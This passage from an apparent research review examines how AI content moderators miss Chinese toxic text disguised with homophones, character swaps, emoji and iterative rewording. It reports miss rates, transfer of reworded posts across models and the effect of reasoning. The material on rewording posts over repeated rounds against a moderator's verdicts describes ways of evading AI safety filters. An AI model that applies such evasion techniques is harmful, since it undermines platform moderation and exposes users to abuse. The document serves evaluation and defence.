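| Average | 59.5% | 68.4% | 69.5% |

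Indirect wording raised the average miss rate by 8.9 points, and disguising the replies added only 1.1 more. Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 missed slightly fewer replies after the disguises were added.

A moderator that catches only a third of the texts has less detection to lose, but the effect of disguise is small even after we account for this. If we calculate d' from the average rates and assume that false positives stayed constant, the disguises lowered d' by about 0.03. The same calculation for CNTP gives a drop of roughly 0.5.

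A better explanation is that there were few insulting words to disguise. CNTP disguised the insulting words themselves, but an indirect reply often contains none. If a moderator already misses the hostility in normal spelling, disguising the reply doesn't make detection any worse.

The comparison between indirect and disguised replies is fairly sound, because the moderators seem to have classified the same texts in both forms. The published miss rates for each disguise all correspond to whole numbers of texts out of 1,055, the number of toxic replies before disguise. But this implies that the researchers counted every disguised reply as still toxic, which is doubtful. In another of their examples, a homophone turns a remark about picking the prettiest female student into one about a student with the surname Lü. If some disguised replies had lost their hostile meaning, the moderators were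 right to let them through, and the true effect of disguise on detection was even smaller.

The comparison between hostile and indirect replies is weaker because the two sets contain different texts. Only 725 of the 1,361 replies were toxic at the hostile stage, against 1,055 at the indirect stage. But a change in the type of hostility can't explain the higher miss rate, because the mix of types hardly changed, based on counts derived from the published percentages. For example, replies based on discriminatory posts made up 50 percent of the hostile set and 51 percent of the indirect set.

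The model that wrote the indirect replies had been trained against GPT-4o-mini, which was not among the seven moderators. Kang and colleagues also trained a version without GPT-4o-mini, and human raters found its replies almost as indirect. GPT-5.4, Claude and Qwen3-8B missed an average of 47.9 percent of the hostile replies, 53.1 percent of the indirect replies from the version trained without GPT-4o-mini, and 59.1 percent of those from the version trained against it. For these three models, indirect wording by itself thus accounts for about half of the increase, and training against a moderator accounts for the other half.

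### Results by disguise

Kang and colleagues give separate results for each disguise on four of the models. The top row shows the same indirect replies in normal spelling.

| Disguise | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% | 44.8% | 64.1% |
| Homophones | 68.7% | 71.2% | 79.5% | 53.0% | 68.1% |
| Traditional characters | 68.4% | 66.8% | 79.8% | 45.6% | 65.2% |
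| Swapped characters | 67.1% | 66.6% | 79.6% | 46.5% | 65.0% |
| Emoji | 70.8% | 66.4% | 75.6% | 41.6% | 63.6% |

Homophones raised the average miss rate the most, as they did on CNTP, but almost all of the increase came from Claude and Qwen3-8B. With emoji, GPT-5.4's miss rate rose by about three points, while Gemini's and Qwen3-8B's fell by about three.

The miss rate also depends on which model disguises the text. The researchers had trained small models for each type of disguise, and they repeated the test with an untrained one. When the untrained model disguised the replies, the average miss rate of GPT-5.4, Claude and Qwen3-8B was 45.4 percent, compared with 59.1 percent for the undisguised replies. With homophones, GPT-5.4's miss rate halved, from 67.5 to 33.7 percent.

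Kang and colleagues suggest that the untrained model applied the disguises inconsistently or changed the meaning. A clumsy disguise might also make an innocent-looking sentence seem suspicious, but the study did not test this with disguised harmless sentences.

### Sarcasm and stereotypes

The researchers also sorted the original posts behind the replies into four types of hostility. Averaging their results for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gives these miss rates:

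| Type of original post | Hostile replies | Indirect replies | Indirect and disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | 47.6% | 55.1% | 56.5% |
| Discrimination | 70.4% | 75.9% | 77.2% |
| Stereotype | 45.9% | 66.1% | 66.7% |
| Sarcasm | 65.4% | 84.9% | 86.4% |

Indirect wording raised the miss rate by about 20 points for replies based on stereotypes or sarcasm, but by less than 8 points for the other two types. Disguise added less than 2 points for every type. Gemini did worst on sarcasm and missed 91.6 percent of the disguised replies.

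Replies based on discriminatory posts had a high miss rate from the start. Some of these misses may be reasonable decisions. One sample reply in the study answers a question about hiring bias by describing a woman whom employers ignored once they saw her sex. Few content rules would forbid this reply, which reports discrimination. The paper doesn't say whether the sample counted as toxic in the test.

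Three annotators with a background in Chinese linguistics rated the disguised replies 3.97 out of 5 for harmfulness, which supports the view that most of them were hostile. But the annotators read each reply with its surrounding discussion, while the moderators received only the reply. A sarcastic remark may be impossible to recognize without the comment it mocks.

### How much did disguise add on existing posts?

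Kang and colleagues tested the same seven moderators on five public collections of Chinese toxic text. Two of these, ToxiCN and CNTP, allow a rough comparison because CNTP consists of disguised text drawn from ToxiCN.

| Moderator | ToxiCN | CNTP | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 82.9% | 88.7% | +5.8 |
| Baidu | 85.2% | 88.1% | +2.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.7% | 58.5% | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.4% | 43.5% | -5.9 |
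| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.9% | 49.5% | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.7% | 31.9% | -1.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.3% | 30.0% | +9.7 |
| Average | 52.2% | 55.7% | +3.6 |

(The average difference is calculated before rounding.)

If the results are taken at face value, the moderators missed about half of the toxic posts with or without disguise. Disguise would account for less than 4 percentage points of the 55.7 percent they missed on CNTP. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-R1 did clearly worse on the disguised set, but Gemini did better.

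However, the two samples aren't original and disguised versions of the same posts. The paper doesn't specify which of CNTP's eight disguises its sample contained, or whether it also included sentences in their original spelling. The posts may differ in other ways, since every toxic sentence in CNTP has a passage that the researchers could mark as toxic and disguise, while ToxiCN also contains indirect toxicity. If CNTP's sentences were easier to recognize as toxic than ToxiCN's before they were disguised, the comparison understates how much disguise reduces detection.

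Miss rates can also vary for reasons unrelated to deliberate disguise. On the other three collections they averaged 52.1, 52.2 and 59.6 percent, a spread of 7.5 points. The highest rate, on the cyberbullying collection SCCD, exceeds the rate on CNTP. The gap between ToxiCN and CNTP is 3.6 points, less than half that spread.

The five language models in Kang and colleagues' study missed 39 percent of the ToxiCN posts at baseline, while the older models in Yang and colleagues' study missed only 14 percent of CNTP's original sentences on average. Newer models are unlikely to be so much worse at recognizing ordinary insults. The ToxiCN posts may have been harder. The instructions may also have set a stricter standard, and Qwen-turbo's results on CNTP showed how much the wording of instructions can matter.

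False positive rates would help separate these explanations, but Kang and colleagues don't report them for the seven moderators. A moderator that misses 52 percent of toxic posts has a d' of about 2.0 if it flags 2 percent of harmless posts, and about 0.8 if it flags 20 percent.

Gemini's better result on CNTP is ambiguous for the same reason. The model may recognize disguised words well, or it may be more likely to flag strange-looking text, toxic or not.

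### The same texts before and after disguise

Wang and colleagues provide the comparison that CITA lacks, with matched texts and disguised harmless ones. Disguise raised their twelve models' average miss rate on harmful texts by 6.1 percentage points, and by 12.5 points when the researchers disguised both the words that decide the label and the text around them. The false positive rate also rose, so a stricter threshold can't explain the extra misses, and the models had become worse at distinguishing harmful text from harmless text.

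Readers could still make out the disguised characters. Two annotators saw 572 of them without context and identified the original character 99 percent of the time.

Disguising the text reduced accuracy much more for some models than for others. The next table shows their accuracy on 157 texts in which as many characters as possible were disguised. The models chose one of four labels for each text: hostile to a group, abusive to a person, benign, or too unclear to judge.

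| Model | Original texts | Split characters | Look-alike symbols from other scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.2% | 66.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 69.4% | 63.1% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.7% | 63.7% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.0% | 63.1% | 49.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.6% | 41.4% | 42.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost almost nothing, so its good result on CNTP more plausibly reflects real skill with disguised text. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate on the original texts but lost 21 points when look-alike symbols disguised them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost about 17 points with either disguise.

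A model that labels a hostile text abusive is marked wrong even though it recognized the text as harmful, so accuracy here is not a detection rate. Some errors on the original texts also reflect hard cases. Before the annotators settled their differences, their agreement on the labels was only 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 157 texts, differences of a few points between models may be due to chance.

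None of these disguises is based on sound, so the study leaves open how the newer models would handle homophones on matched texts.

### Repeated rewording of real posts

Jian and colleagues, most of whom work at Alibaba, collected 5,002 posts, already disguised by their writers, from Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms. All had escaped moderation until users reported them. About a fifth are abusive. The rest are pornography, spam, gambling and fraud, or advertising meant to lure users to other services. Moderation experts recorded what each post really meant.

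A language model reworded the posts over twelve rounds, using the moderator's verdicts from each round to improve the next. The researchers counted a post as missed if the moderator allowed the reworded version and another language model, which saw both versions, found the harmful meaning still recognizable.

The table compares the posts as found with the reworded ones. The study gives no separate rate for abusive posts as found.

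| Model | All posts as found | All posts after rewording | Abusive posts after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% | 46.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% | 57.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% | 62.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% | 71.1% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% | 78.6% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% | 62.5% |

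Only the last column is relevant to toxicity. After rewording, the seven models missed well over half of the abusive posts. This was still the lowest miss rate of the five categories, and pornography had the highest at 91.7 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the fewest posts overall, although it had missed the most of any language model in CITA.

The 38.4 percent for posts as found is not a clean baseline, because the writers had already disguised the posts and the collection includes only those that had got past a platform's moderation. The experts' notes on what each post meant could have served as plainly worded versions, but Jian and colleagues don't report how the moderators would have judged them.

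The moderators also had instructions to pass a post when the evidence was insufficient, and to require clear proof of an attack for abuse. The same instructions applied before and after rewording, so they don't explain the increase, but they probably raise both rates. Jian and colleagues didn't measure false positives.

### Why the increase depends on the attacker

The 42-point increase reflects both rewording and repeated attempts. The rate for the original posts comes from one try per post, while the rate after rewording comes from the best approach found in twelve rounds. Chouldechova and colleagues criticized a similar mismatch in tests of chatbots. Jian and colleagues chose the best approach for each group of similar posts, which gives the attacker less of an advantage than choosing the best version of each post would. Most of the increase came in the early rounds.

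A transfer test gives some idea of how well rewording works without feedback from the moderator being tested. For each of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the researchers took 1,000 posts reworded against that model and gave them to the other two, which missed 49 to 55 percent. Those rates were 14 to 21 points higher than for posts that had not been reworded, compared with an increase of 36 to 41 points when the rewording targeted the model itself. So roughly half of the effect, or slightly less, carried over to models that the rewording had not been tuned against.

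The result depends even more on which model rewords the posts. With the study's main rewriting model, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 73.0 percent of the posts. With another open-weight model, it missed 39.9 percent, barely more than the 37.1 percent for the original posts. With GPT-5.5, it missed only 12.3 percent, because GPT-5.5 refused most of the requests, added warnings or produced acceptable text. For abusive posts alone, the three rates were 48.3, 24.0 and 1.2 percent. Each rewriting model also judged whether the meaning had survived, so some of these differences may come from how strictly each model judged.

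Human reviewers checked that judgement on 438 reworded posts that had got past one of the study's thirteen moderators (the seven in the table and six small models). The reviewers found that the meaning was still harmful in 84 percent of the posts the language model had judged harmful, but also in 77 percent of the posts it had not.

Jian and colleagues conclude that their miss rates are a conservative lower bound. This doesn't quite follow. If the reviewers' proportions hold for the seven frontier models, about 67 of the 80.3 percent were real misses:

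0.803 × 0.84 = 0.67

The remaining 19.7 percent of posts include some that the moderator blocked and some that it passed but the language model found unrecognizable. If the moderator had passed all of them, they would add 15 points to the average. The true average is therefore between roughly 67 and 82 percent, and could be lower than the published figure.

The judging model and the reviewers also had the post's original meaning to go on, whereas someone who sees only the reworded version may not recognize the harm. An insult that nobody can decode does much less damage, so a moderator that lets it through makes a less serious mistake.

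### How far the tests lag behind current models

The studies are only a few months old, but the frontier models they tested from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are already a full generation behind. OpenAI has moved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2, Anthropic from Claude 4.6 to Claude Fable 5.2, and Google from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4. DeepSeek-R1, which missed the fewest disguised replies in CITA, dates from January 2025.

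No one seems to have published a test yet of how well the newest models detect disguised insults. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra as a moderator in October, but on harmful requests and phishing emails.

Other recent studies of moderation also use older models. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, November 2026) examines how moderators treat slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed, and its general-purpose models include GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemma 2. The commercial models in *PersonaHate* (2026), a hate speech study from the same month, include Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash but also the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

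The newer models may well do better, but CITA suggests that a more powerful model doesn't necessarily miss less. Kang and colleagues compared several sizes of Qwen3. The version with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) missed 46.7 percent of the disguised replies, the 14-billion version missed 65.1 percent, and the 32-billion version missed 51.0 percent.

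## Do reasoning models detect disguised toxicity better?

Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before answering. This training has made models much better at mathematics and programming, but there is little evidence that it helps them detect disguised toxicity. On a set of real disguised comments, two reasoning models did about as well as the best ordinary model. When researchers asked ordinary models to reason step by step, the models missed more insults.

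The case for reasoning is stronger for implicit toxicity. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) reports that models do significantly better on such text when they write out their reasoning before the label. In *SoftHateBench* (2026), three small models did badly on hostile statements without openly hateful wording, but did better when given the unstated premise and the general principle that link each statement to its hostile conclusion. A disguised insult has no missing premise, so reasoning can help only if it leads the model to try other readings of the text.

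### 500 comments from RedNote

PCR-ToxiCN, Guo and colleagues' collection of RedNote comments, contains 250 offensive and 250 harmless comments in which the writers replaced words with something that sounds similar. The harmless substitutions are mostly wordplay or typing errors. For example, one commenter asks for a chance but writes part of the word "chance" with the character for "chicken". Because it includes these harmless comments, PCR-ToxiCN, unlike CNTP, can be used to measure how often a moderator flags harmless text with odd spelling. It doesn't include the original wording, so it can't be used to measure how much detection drops when words are replaced.

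Three native speakers labelled every comment, with high agreement (0.815 out of 1). The writers substituted other Chinese characters in 352 comments, Latin letters in 87, numerals in 32, and a mixture in 29. The instructions for the ordinary models included a warning that the text might contain homophones.

The table shows results for five ordinary models and two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The d' values are calculated from the published rates.

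| Model | Type | False positives (of 250) | Recall | Published F1 | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 19 | 54.4% | 0.672 | 1.54 |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning | 34 | 57.2% | 0.670 | 1.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Ordinary | 38 | 58.8% | 0.662 | 1.25 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Ordinary | 37 | 52.4% | 0.627 | 1.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ordinary | 16 | 47.2% | 0.615 | 1.45 |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 6 | 43.6% | 0.597 | 1.82 |
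| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 21 | 42.0% | 0.559 | 1.18 |

Even the best of the seven missed about four in ten offensive comments. The two reasoning models have the highest published F1 scores, but the score for Qwen2.5-72B looks like an arithmetic slip. Its published precision is 79.5 percent and its recall 58.8 percent, which gives:

F1 = 2 × 0.795 × 0.588 ÷ (0.795 + 0.588) = 0.676

This would put an ordinary model in first place. The other six scores match their counts. With only 500 comments, differences of less than 0.01 are not meaningful, so the top three are effectively tied.

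Guo and colleagues also break down the results by type of substitution for QwQ-32B and the three Qwen2.5 models. Replaced Chinese characters were by far the hardest, with F1 scores from 0.44 to 0.59, compared with 0.83 to 0.89 for Latin letters. QwQ-32B did best on replaced characters, but Qwen2.5-72B scored higher than it did on Latin letters.

### How thresholds change the ranking

GPT-4o is second to last on F1 but first on separability. It caught 109 of the 250 offensive comments and flagged 6 of the 250 harmless ones:

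d' = z(0.436) - z(0.024) = -0.16 + 1.98 = 1.82

The same calculation for o3-mini and Qwen2.5-72B gives:

d' = z(0.544) - z(0.076) = 0.11 + 1.43 = 1.54

d' = z(0.588) - z(0.152) = 0.22 + 1.03 = 1.25

On these figures, GPT-4o missed so many insults mainly because its threshold was strict. Its d' of 1.82 implies that it would have caught about 65 percent of the offensive comments, compared with o3-mini's 54 percent, if it had flagged harmless ones as often as o3-mini did.

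However, six false positives is a small number to base a ranking on. Five more would have put GPT-4o level with o3-mini. Its underlying false positive rate could easily be from 1 to 5 percent, which corresponds to a d' from about 2.2 down to 1.5.

The formula may also inflate GPT-4o's d', because GPT-4o had the strictest threshold of the seven models. If disguise spreads out the toxic scores more than the harmless ones, a stricter threshold raises d' even when detection is no better. The safest reading is that these results don't show an advantage for reasoning models once false positives are counted.

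### Asking ordinary models to reason

Guo and colleagues also asked the five ordinary models to analyse each comment step by step before giving a verdict. In the next table, the first figure in each cell is for a direct answer and the second for step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Recall | False positives (of 250) | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.6% → 37.2% | 6 → 6 | 1.82 → 1.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.2% → 41.6% | 16 → 16 | 1.45 → 1.31 |
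| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% → 36.8% | 21 → 19 | 1.18 → 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 52.4% → 40.4% | 37 → 20 | 1.11 → 1.16 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58.8% → 47.2% | 38 → 15 | 1.25 → 1.48 |
| Average | 48.8% → 40.6% | 23.6 → 15.2 | 1.36 → 1.34 |

Recall fell for every model, and Guo and colleagues conclude that this kind of reasoning can hinder detection. But false positives also fell, by more than a third on average, and average separability hardly changed.

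Qwen2.5-72B shows the difference most clearly. It caught 29 fewer offensive comments when it reasoned, but it also flagged 23 fewer harmless ones, and its d' rose:

d' = z(0.472) - z(0.060) = -0.07 + 1.55 = 1.48

The rise may not be a real improvement, for the same reason that GPT-4o's lead is doubtful. A stricter threshold alone could produce both sets of figures if the toxic scores were about 1.8 times as spread out as the harmless ones. Whether or not the rise is real, the lower recall doesn't show that Qwen2.5-72B became worse at distinguishing toxic comments from harmless ones.

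A stricter threshold explains the results for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 less well. GPT-4o caught 16 fewer offensive comments and Llama 3.3 caught 14 fewer, but both flagged as many harmless ones as before. Reasoning may have made them worse at telling the two kinds of comment apart, although the change in d' could be due to chance. The step-by-step instruction also worded the model's role slightly differently, so reasoning was not the only change.

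### Sound reasoning about the wrong sentence

One of the Chinese comments literally reads "This building is sheltered from the wind." Read aloud, it sounds almost the same as the Chinese for "This idiot has gone crazy." To recognize the insult, a reader has to change some characters and divide the syllables into different words.

GPT-4o first described the sentence as ordinary, with no insulting, discriminatory or hateful language, personal attack or extreme vulgarity. It then considered whether homophones or special symbols gave the text a second, offensive meaning, and reported finding none. Qwen2.5-32B also judged the sentence harmless, reasoning that it states the objective fact that a building can block the wind.

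Everything in these analyses is true of the literal sentence except GPT-4o's report on homophones. The model addressed the right question but answered it without working out what else the syllables could mean. Once it accepted the literal reading, each further step gave it another reason to judge the comment harmless.

One example can't show how often this happens, but other results also suggest that the hard step is recovering the original word. GPT-4o's recall on the same comments rose to 50 percent when the researchers added the pinyin to the text. *Phun-Bench* (Yue, Shen and Lu, 2026) tested models on Chinese puns that rely on words that sound the same. All of the models, including the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, picked out more than 90 percent of the pun words but recovered far fewer of the words they stood for.

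### Matched and unmatched comparisons

Most comparisons between reasoning and ordinary models provide little evidence about the effect of reasoning, because the models differ in other ways. For example, o3-mini and GPT-4o differ in size and training data as well as in how they answer. So although o3-mini had the second-largest detection loss of nine models on CNTP, that doesn't show that reasoning caused the loss. Results for R1-Llama-8B also don't show how well the full DeepSeek-R1 would do, because R1-Llama-8B only learned from R1's output.

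The results of Kang and colleagues show that such comparisons can be misleading. DeepSeek-R1 missed the fewest of their disguised replies, while Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the most of the language models they tested. Both models reason before they answer.

A matched comparison uses one model with reasoning switched on and off. Many current models, but not all, have a setting for this. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) had to use a smaller Gemini model because Gemini 3.1 Pro always does at least some reasoning. For the same reason, no one outside Google can easily test whether reasoning explains why Gemini 3.1 Pro lost so little accuracy on disguised characters in the study by Wang and colleagues.

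No one seems to have published a matched test on the same insults before and after disguise. The closest comparison on disguised text is between the reasoning model QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B, the ordinary model it was developed from. On the RedNote comments, QwQ-32B caught 12 more of the 250 offensive ones and flagged three fewer harmless ones. Its d' was 1.28, compared with 1.11 for Qwen2.5-32B. This is the study's best evidence that reasoning helps, but a difference of that size could be due to chance.

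The same two models ranked in the opposite order on other Chinese text. *CARO* (Wu, Lu and Mou, 2026) tested them on posts from social platforms and public datasets, without adding any disguise. The average F1 was 74.3 percent for Qwen2.5-32B and 69.1 percent for QwQ-32B. DeepSeek-R1 also scored lower, at 77.1 percent, than DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base, at 80.3 percent. In the biased and discriminatory text category, the reasoning model in each pair trailed by about six or seven points.

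Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models produce too many irrelevant thoughts. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, classified a friendly remark as discriminatory. The writer had said that all the Indians they know dance when they hear music. In the building example, reasoning led to the opposite mistake, a miss. The effect also varied by subject. On political content, the reasoning model QwQ-32B beat Qwen2.5-32B by 16 points.

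Tests on related tasks that compared the same models with and without reasoning don't suggest a general benefit either. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests how well models handle individual characters, which matters for detecting some disguises. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.819 with reasoning and 0.899 without it. Reasoning made little difference to Gemma4-31B's score. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) tested GPT, Claude and Gemini models on recognizing texts written to hijack a chatbot. All of them had a lower F1 with reasoning than without, although the test allowed only a small amount of reasoning and used a single threshold.

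### Reasoning and low false positive rates

A moderator on a large platform needs a low false positive rate because most posts are harmless. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested how models perform under this constraint with and without reasoning, using nine sets of prompts and chatbot replies labelled safe or unsafe. The study did not disguise the texts, so its results don't show whether reasoning helps models recover hidden words.

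One of the models was a version of Llama 3 8B that they had trained further as a safety classifier. These are its averages over the nine sets:

| Measure | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the usual cut-off | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.855 | 0.884 |
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Recall at a 5% false positive rate | 46.0% | 62.6% |

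Reasoning improved the classifier's accuracy by nearly four points. But at a cut-off high enough that the classifier flagged only 1 percent of safe texts, it caught about a third as many unsafe texts with reasoning as without it.

In the stream from the first section, 27 of every 1,000 texts are toxic. At the usual cut-off, the classifier with reasoning has a recall of 76.9 percent and a false positive rate of 15.3 percent, so it would catch about 21 of the 27 toxic texts and wrongly flag about 149 harmless ones. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the classifier would wrongly flag only about 10 harmless texts, but it would catch only about 4 toxic texts with reasoning and 11 without.

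Reasoning can raise a classifier's accuracy without helping it separate unsafe texts from safe ones. On OpenAI's moderation test set, accuracy rose from 66.6 to 81.4 percent with reasoning, while the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.950 to 0.921. The classifier was better at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones without reasoning, but its accuracy was lower because the usual cut-off was in the wrong place.

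Chegini and colleagues trace the poor recall at strict cut-offs to overconfidence. They stopped models at successive points in their reasoning and measured the probability the models gave to the label "unsafe". For one safe text, a model's probability rose from 9 percent at the start of its reasoning to 99 percent at the end. On average, the probability rose in the same way for the safe texts that models wrongly flagged.

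Reasoning therefore pushes most scores close to 0 or 1, including many of the wrong ones. Suppose a moderator may flag only 10 of 1,000 harmless texts, but 30 of them score above 0.99 with reasoning. The cut-off then has to be above 0.99, which excludes every toxic text that scored 0.99 or lower. Without reasoning, more of the wrong scores fall between 0.3 and 0.7, where a moderate cut-off can separate them from the confident, correct ones.

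The pattern was similar for models that the researchers hadn't trained for the task. QwQ-32B's recall at a 1 percent false positive rate was 8.1 percent with reasoning and 31.7 percent without, while its accuracy was almost the same, at 80.6 and 80.4 percent. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was slightly less accurate with reasoning. On safety, reasoning therefore raised the trained classifier's accuracy but hardly improved that of these models.

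Averaging a model's scores with and without reasoning kept much of what each mode did well. The study's main example is a different task from toxicity detection, checking whether a chatbot's answer agrees with its source. At a 1 percent false positive rate, QwQ-32B's recall on questions about COVID-19 was 70.6 percent with reasoning, 26.6 percent without it and 79.2 percent with the averaged scores.

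On safety, the study reports the average for five ordinary Llama and Qwen models that it asked to reason. Qwen2.5-32B is typical:

| Qwen2.5-32B | With reasoning | Without reasoning | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.8% | 80.5% | 82.2% |
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | 24.1% | 36.1% | 33.0% |

Recall with the average was slightly higher than without reasoning for three of the five models and slightly lower for the other two. To use the average, the operator has to run the model twice and have access to its scores, which aren't available from a model that returns only a label.

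It is unclear whether the average would help with disguised insults. If a model reads the sentence about the building literally in both modes, both scores and their average will be low.

### A gain on implicit toxicity

Microsoft's Phi-4 models allow another fairly close comparison. In *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) created Phi-4-reasoning by training the ordinary model Phi-4 on more than 1.4 million prompts with worked-out reasoning from o3-mini. They then gave Phi-4-reasoning a short round of reinforcement learning on about 6,000 mathematics problems to produce Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

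They tested all three on ToxiGen, which also contains neutral statements about the groups its hate speech targets. The d' values are again calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Toxic statements detected | Neutral statements wrongly flagged | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 72.6% | 10.0% | 1.88 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 86.7% | 15.3% | 2.14 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 77.3% | 9.5% | 2.06 |

Phi-4-reasoning caught 14.1 percentage points more of the toxic statements than Phi-4, but it also flagged more neutral statements, so part of the gain came from a lower threshold. At Phi-4-reasoning's false positive rate of 15.3 percent, Phi-4, with its d' of 1.88, would have caught about 80.5 percent of the toxic statements. The lower threshold therefore accounts for roughly 8 points of the gain, and better separability accounts for the other 6.

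Phi-4-reasoning-plus is the clearer success because it beat Phi-4 on both toxic and neutral statements, though by less than 5 points on toxic ones and only half a point on neutral ones. The extra training it received after Phi-4-reasoning used only mathematics, yet its detection rate was more than 9 points lower than Phi-4-reasoning's and its false positive rate was nearly 6 points lower. Training unrelated to toxicity can evidently change a model's threshold for toxicity substantially.

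Abdin and colleagues changed the models' weights, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Their training data also included safety material, which could have improved detection by itself. GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, had a d' of 2.20 on the same test, higher than either Phi reasoning model and close to o3-mini's 2.26.

Reasoning can also change the standard a model applies. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, asked models to estimate what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. In four pairs of models with and without reasoning, reasoning changed the error in the estimates for non-binary people, often increasing it. The researchers read the reasoning and found that the models tended to shift from estimating people's opinions to checking the comment against a list of criteria.

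Such a list of criteria could make a moderator stricter or more lenient, depending on what it contains. GPT-4o's criteria for the building comment were insults, personal attacks and extreme vulgarity. The model can't match a disguised insult to any of these until it has recovered the hidden word.

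## Does the loss appear in other languages and writing systems?

Disguising toxic text also lowers detection in Korean and English, but the size of the loss is hard to compare with the Chinese results. Models may detect toxicity better in one language than another even in normal spelling, and each writing system allows different disguises. Many operators also write the instruction in English whatever the language of the text, and this choice alone can change the result.

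### Disguised Korean

Koreans write in Hangeul, an alphabet whose letters form square blocks, one for each syllable. A writer can disguise a word by changing one letter in a block, and the word will still sound or look much like the original. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied disguised reviews on sites such as Google Maps and Booking.com and sorted the disguises into five classes. Their test set is called KOTOX.

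| Class | What changes | Closest disguise in CNTP |
|---|---|---|
| Phonological | Letters, while the word sounds much the same | Homophones |
| Iconological | Letters or syllables, while the word looks much the same | Look-alike characters |
| Transliteration | The script, or the language a word comes from | Pinyin |
| Syntactic | Spacing or the order of syllables | Shuffled order |
| Pragmatic | Nothing in the words, but symbols or emoji surround them | None |

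The researchers began with 2,294 pairs, each made up of a neutral sentence and a language model's toxic rewrite of it. They disguised both sentences in every pair three times, combining two, three or four changes. Three native speakers then restored 500 disguised sentences to normal spelling. Their versions scored 82 out of 100 on chrF, a measure of shared character sequences, so the disguises left most of the text recoverable.

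Lee and colleagues tested three classifiers, small older-style language models that output a label and don't follow written instructions. They first trained each one on Korean sentences in normal spelling. The table gives F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Classifier | Original texts | Disguised texts | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 76.7 | 65.9 | 10.8 |
| RoBERTa | 91.9 | 70.0 | 21.9 |
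| XLM-R | 95.1 | 53.7 | 41.4 |

XLM-R scored highest of the three models on the original sentences and lowest on the disguised ones. Much of its loss comes from its higher score on original text. Before the Korean training, it scored 79.3 on original text and 56.8 on disguised text. The training raised the original-text score by 16 points and lowered the disguised-text score by 3, so the loss nearly doubled.

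A score of 53.7 is close to random guessing, which gives a macro F1 of about 50. The paper describes the measure as F1 for the toxic class, but it is probably macro F1, because RoBERTa scored 33.3 before its Korean training. A classifier that gives every text in a balanced set the same label has a macro F1 of 33.3, while its F1 for the toxic class would be either 0 or 67.

XLM-R's result is also the least certain. The researchers trained each classifier three times from different random starting points, and for XLM-R they report an average of 95.1 with a spread of ±47.6. These numbers can't both be right, because no score can exceed 100, so three scores that average 95.1 must all be above 85. RoBERTa's loss of 21.9 points, with a spread of ±7.7, is safer to quote.

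More changes per sentence caused larger losses. HateBERT, again trained only on normal spelling, fell from 76.7 to 69.9 with two changes, to 64.5 with three and to 63.0 with four.

These classifiers are much weaker than the models tested on CNTP, so their losses don't show that Korean is harder than Chinese. Disguised Korean is also a problem for large models, judging by GPT-4.1, the only large commercial model in the study. Small classifiers trained on disguised text came close to its classification score or beat it, even though GPT-4.1 was given five worked examples. GPT-4.1 also had trouble restoring disguised neutral sentences, scoring 52.6 on chrF with five examples, about 30 points below the native speakers.

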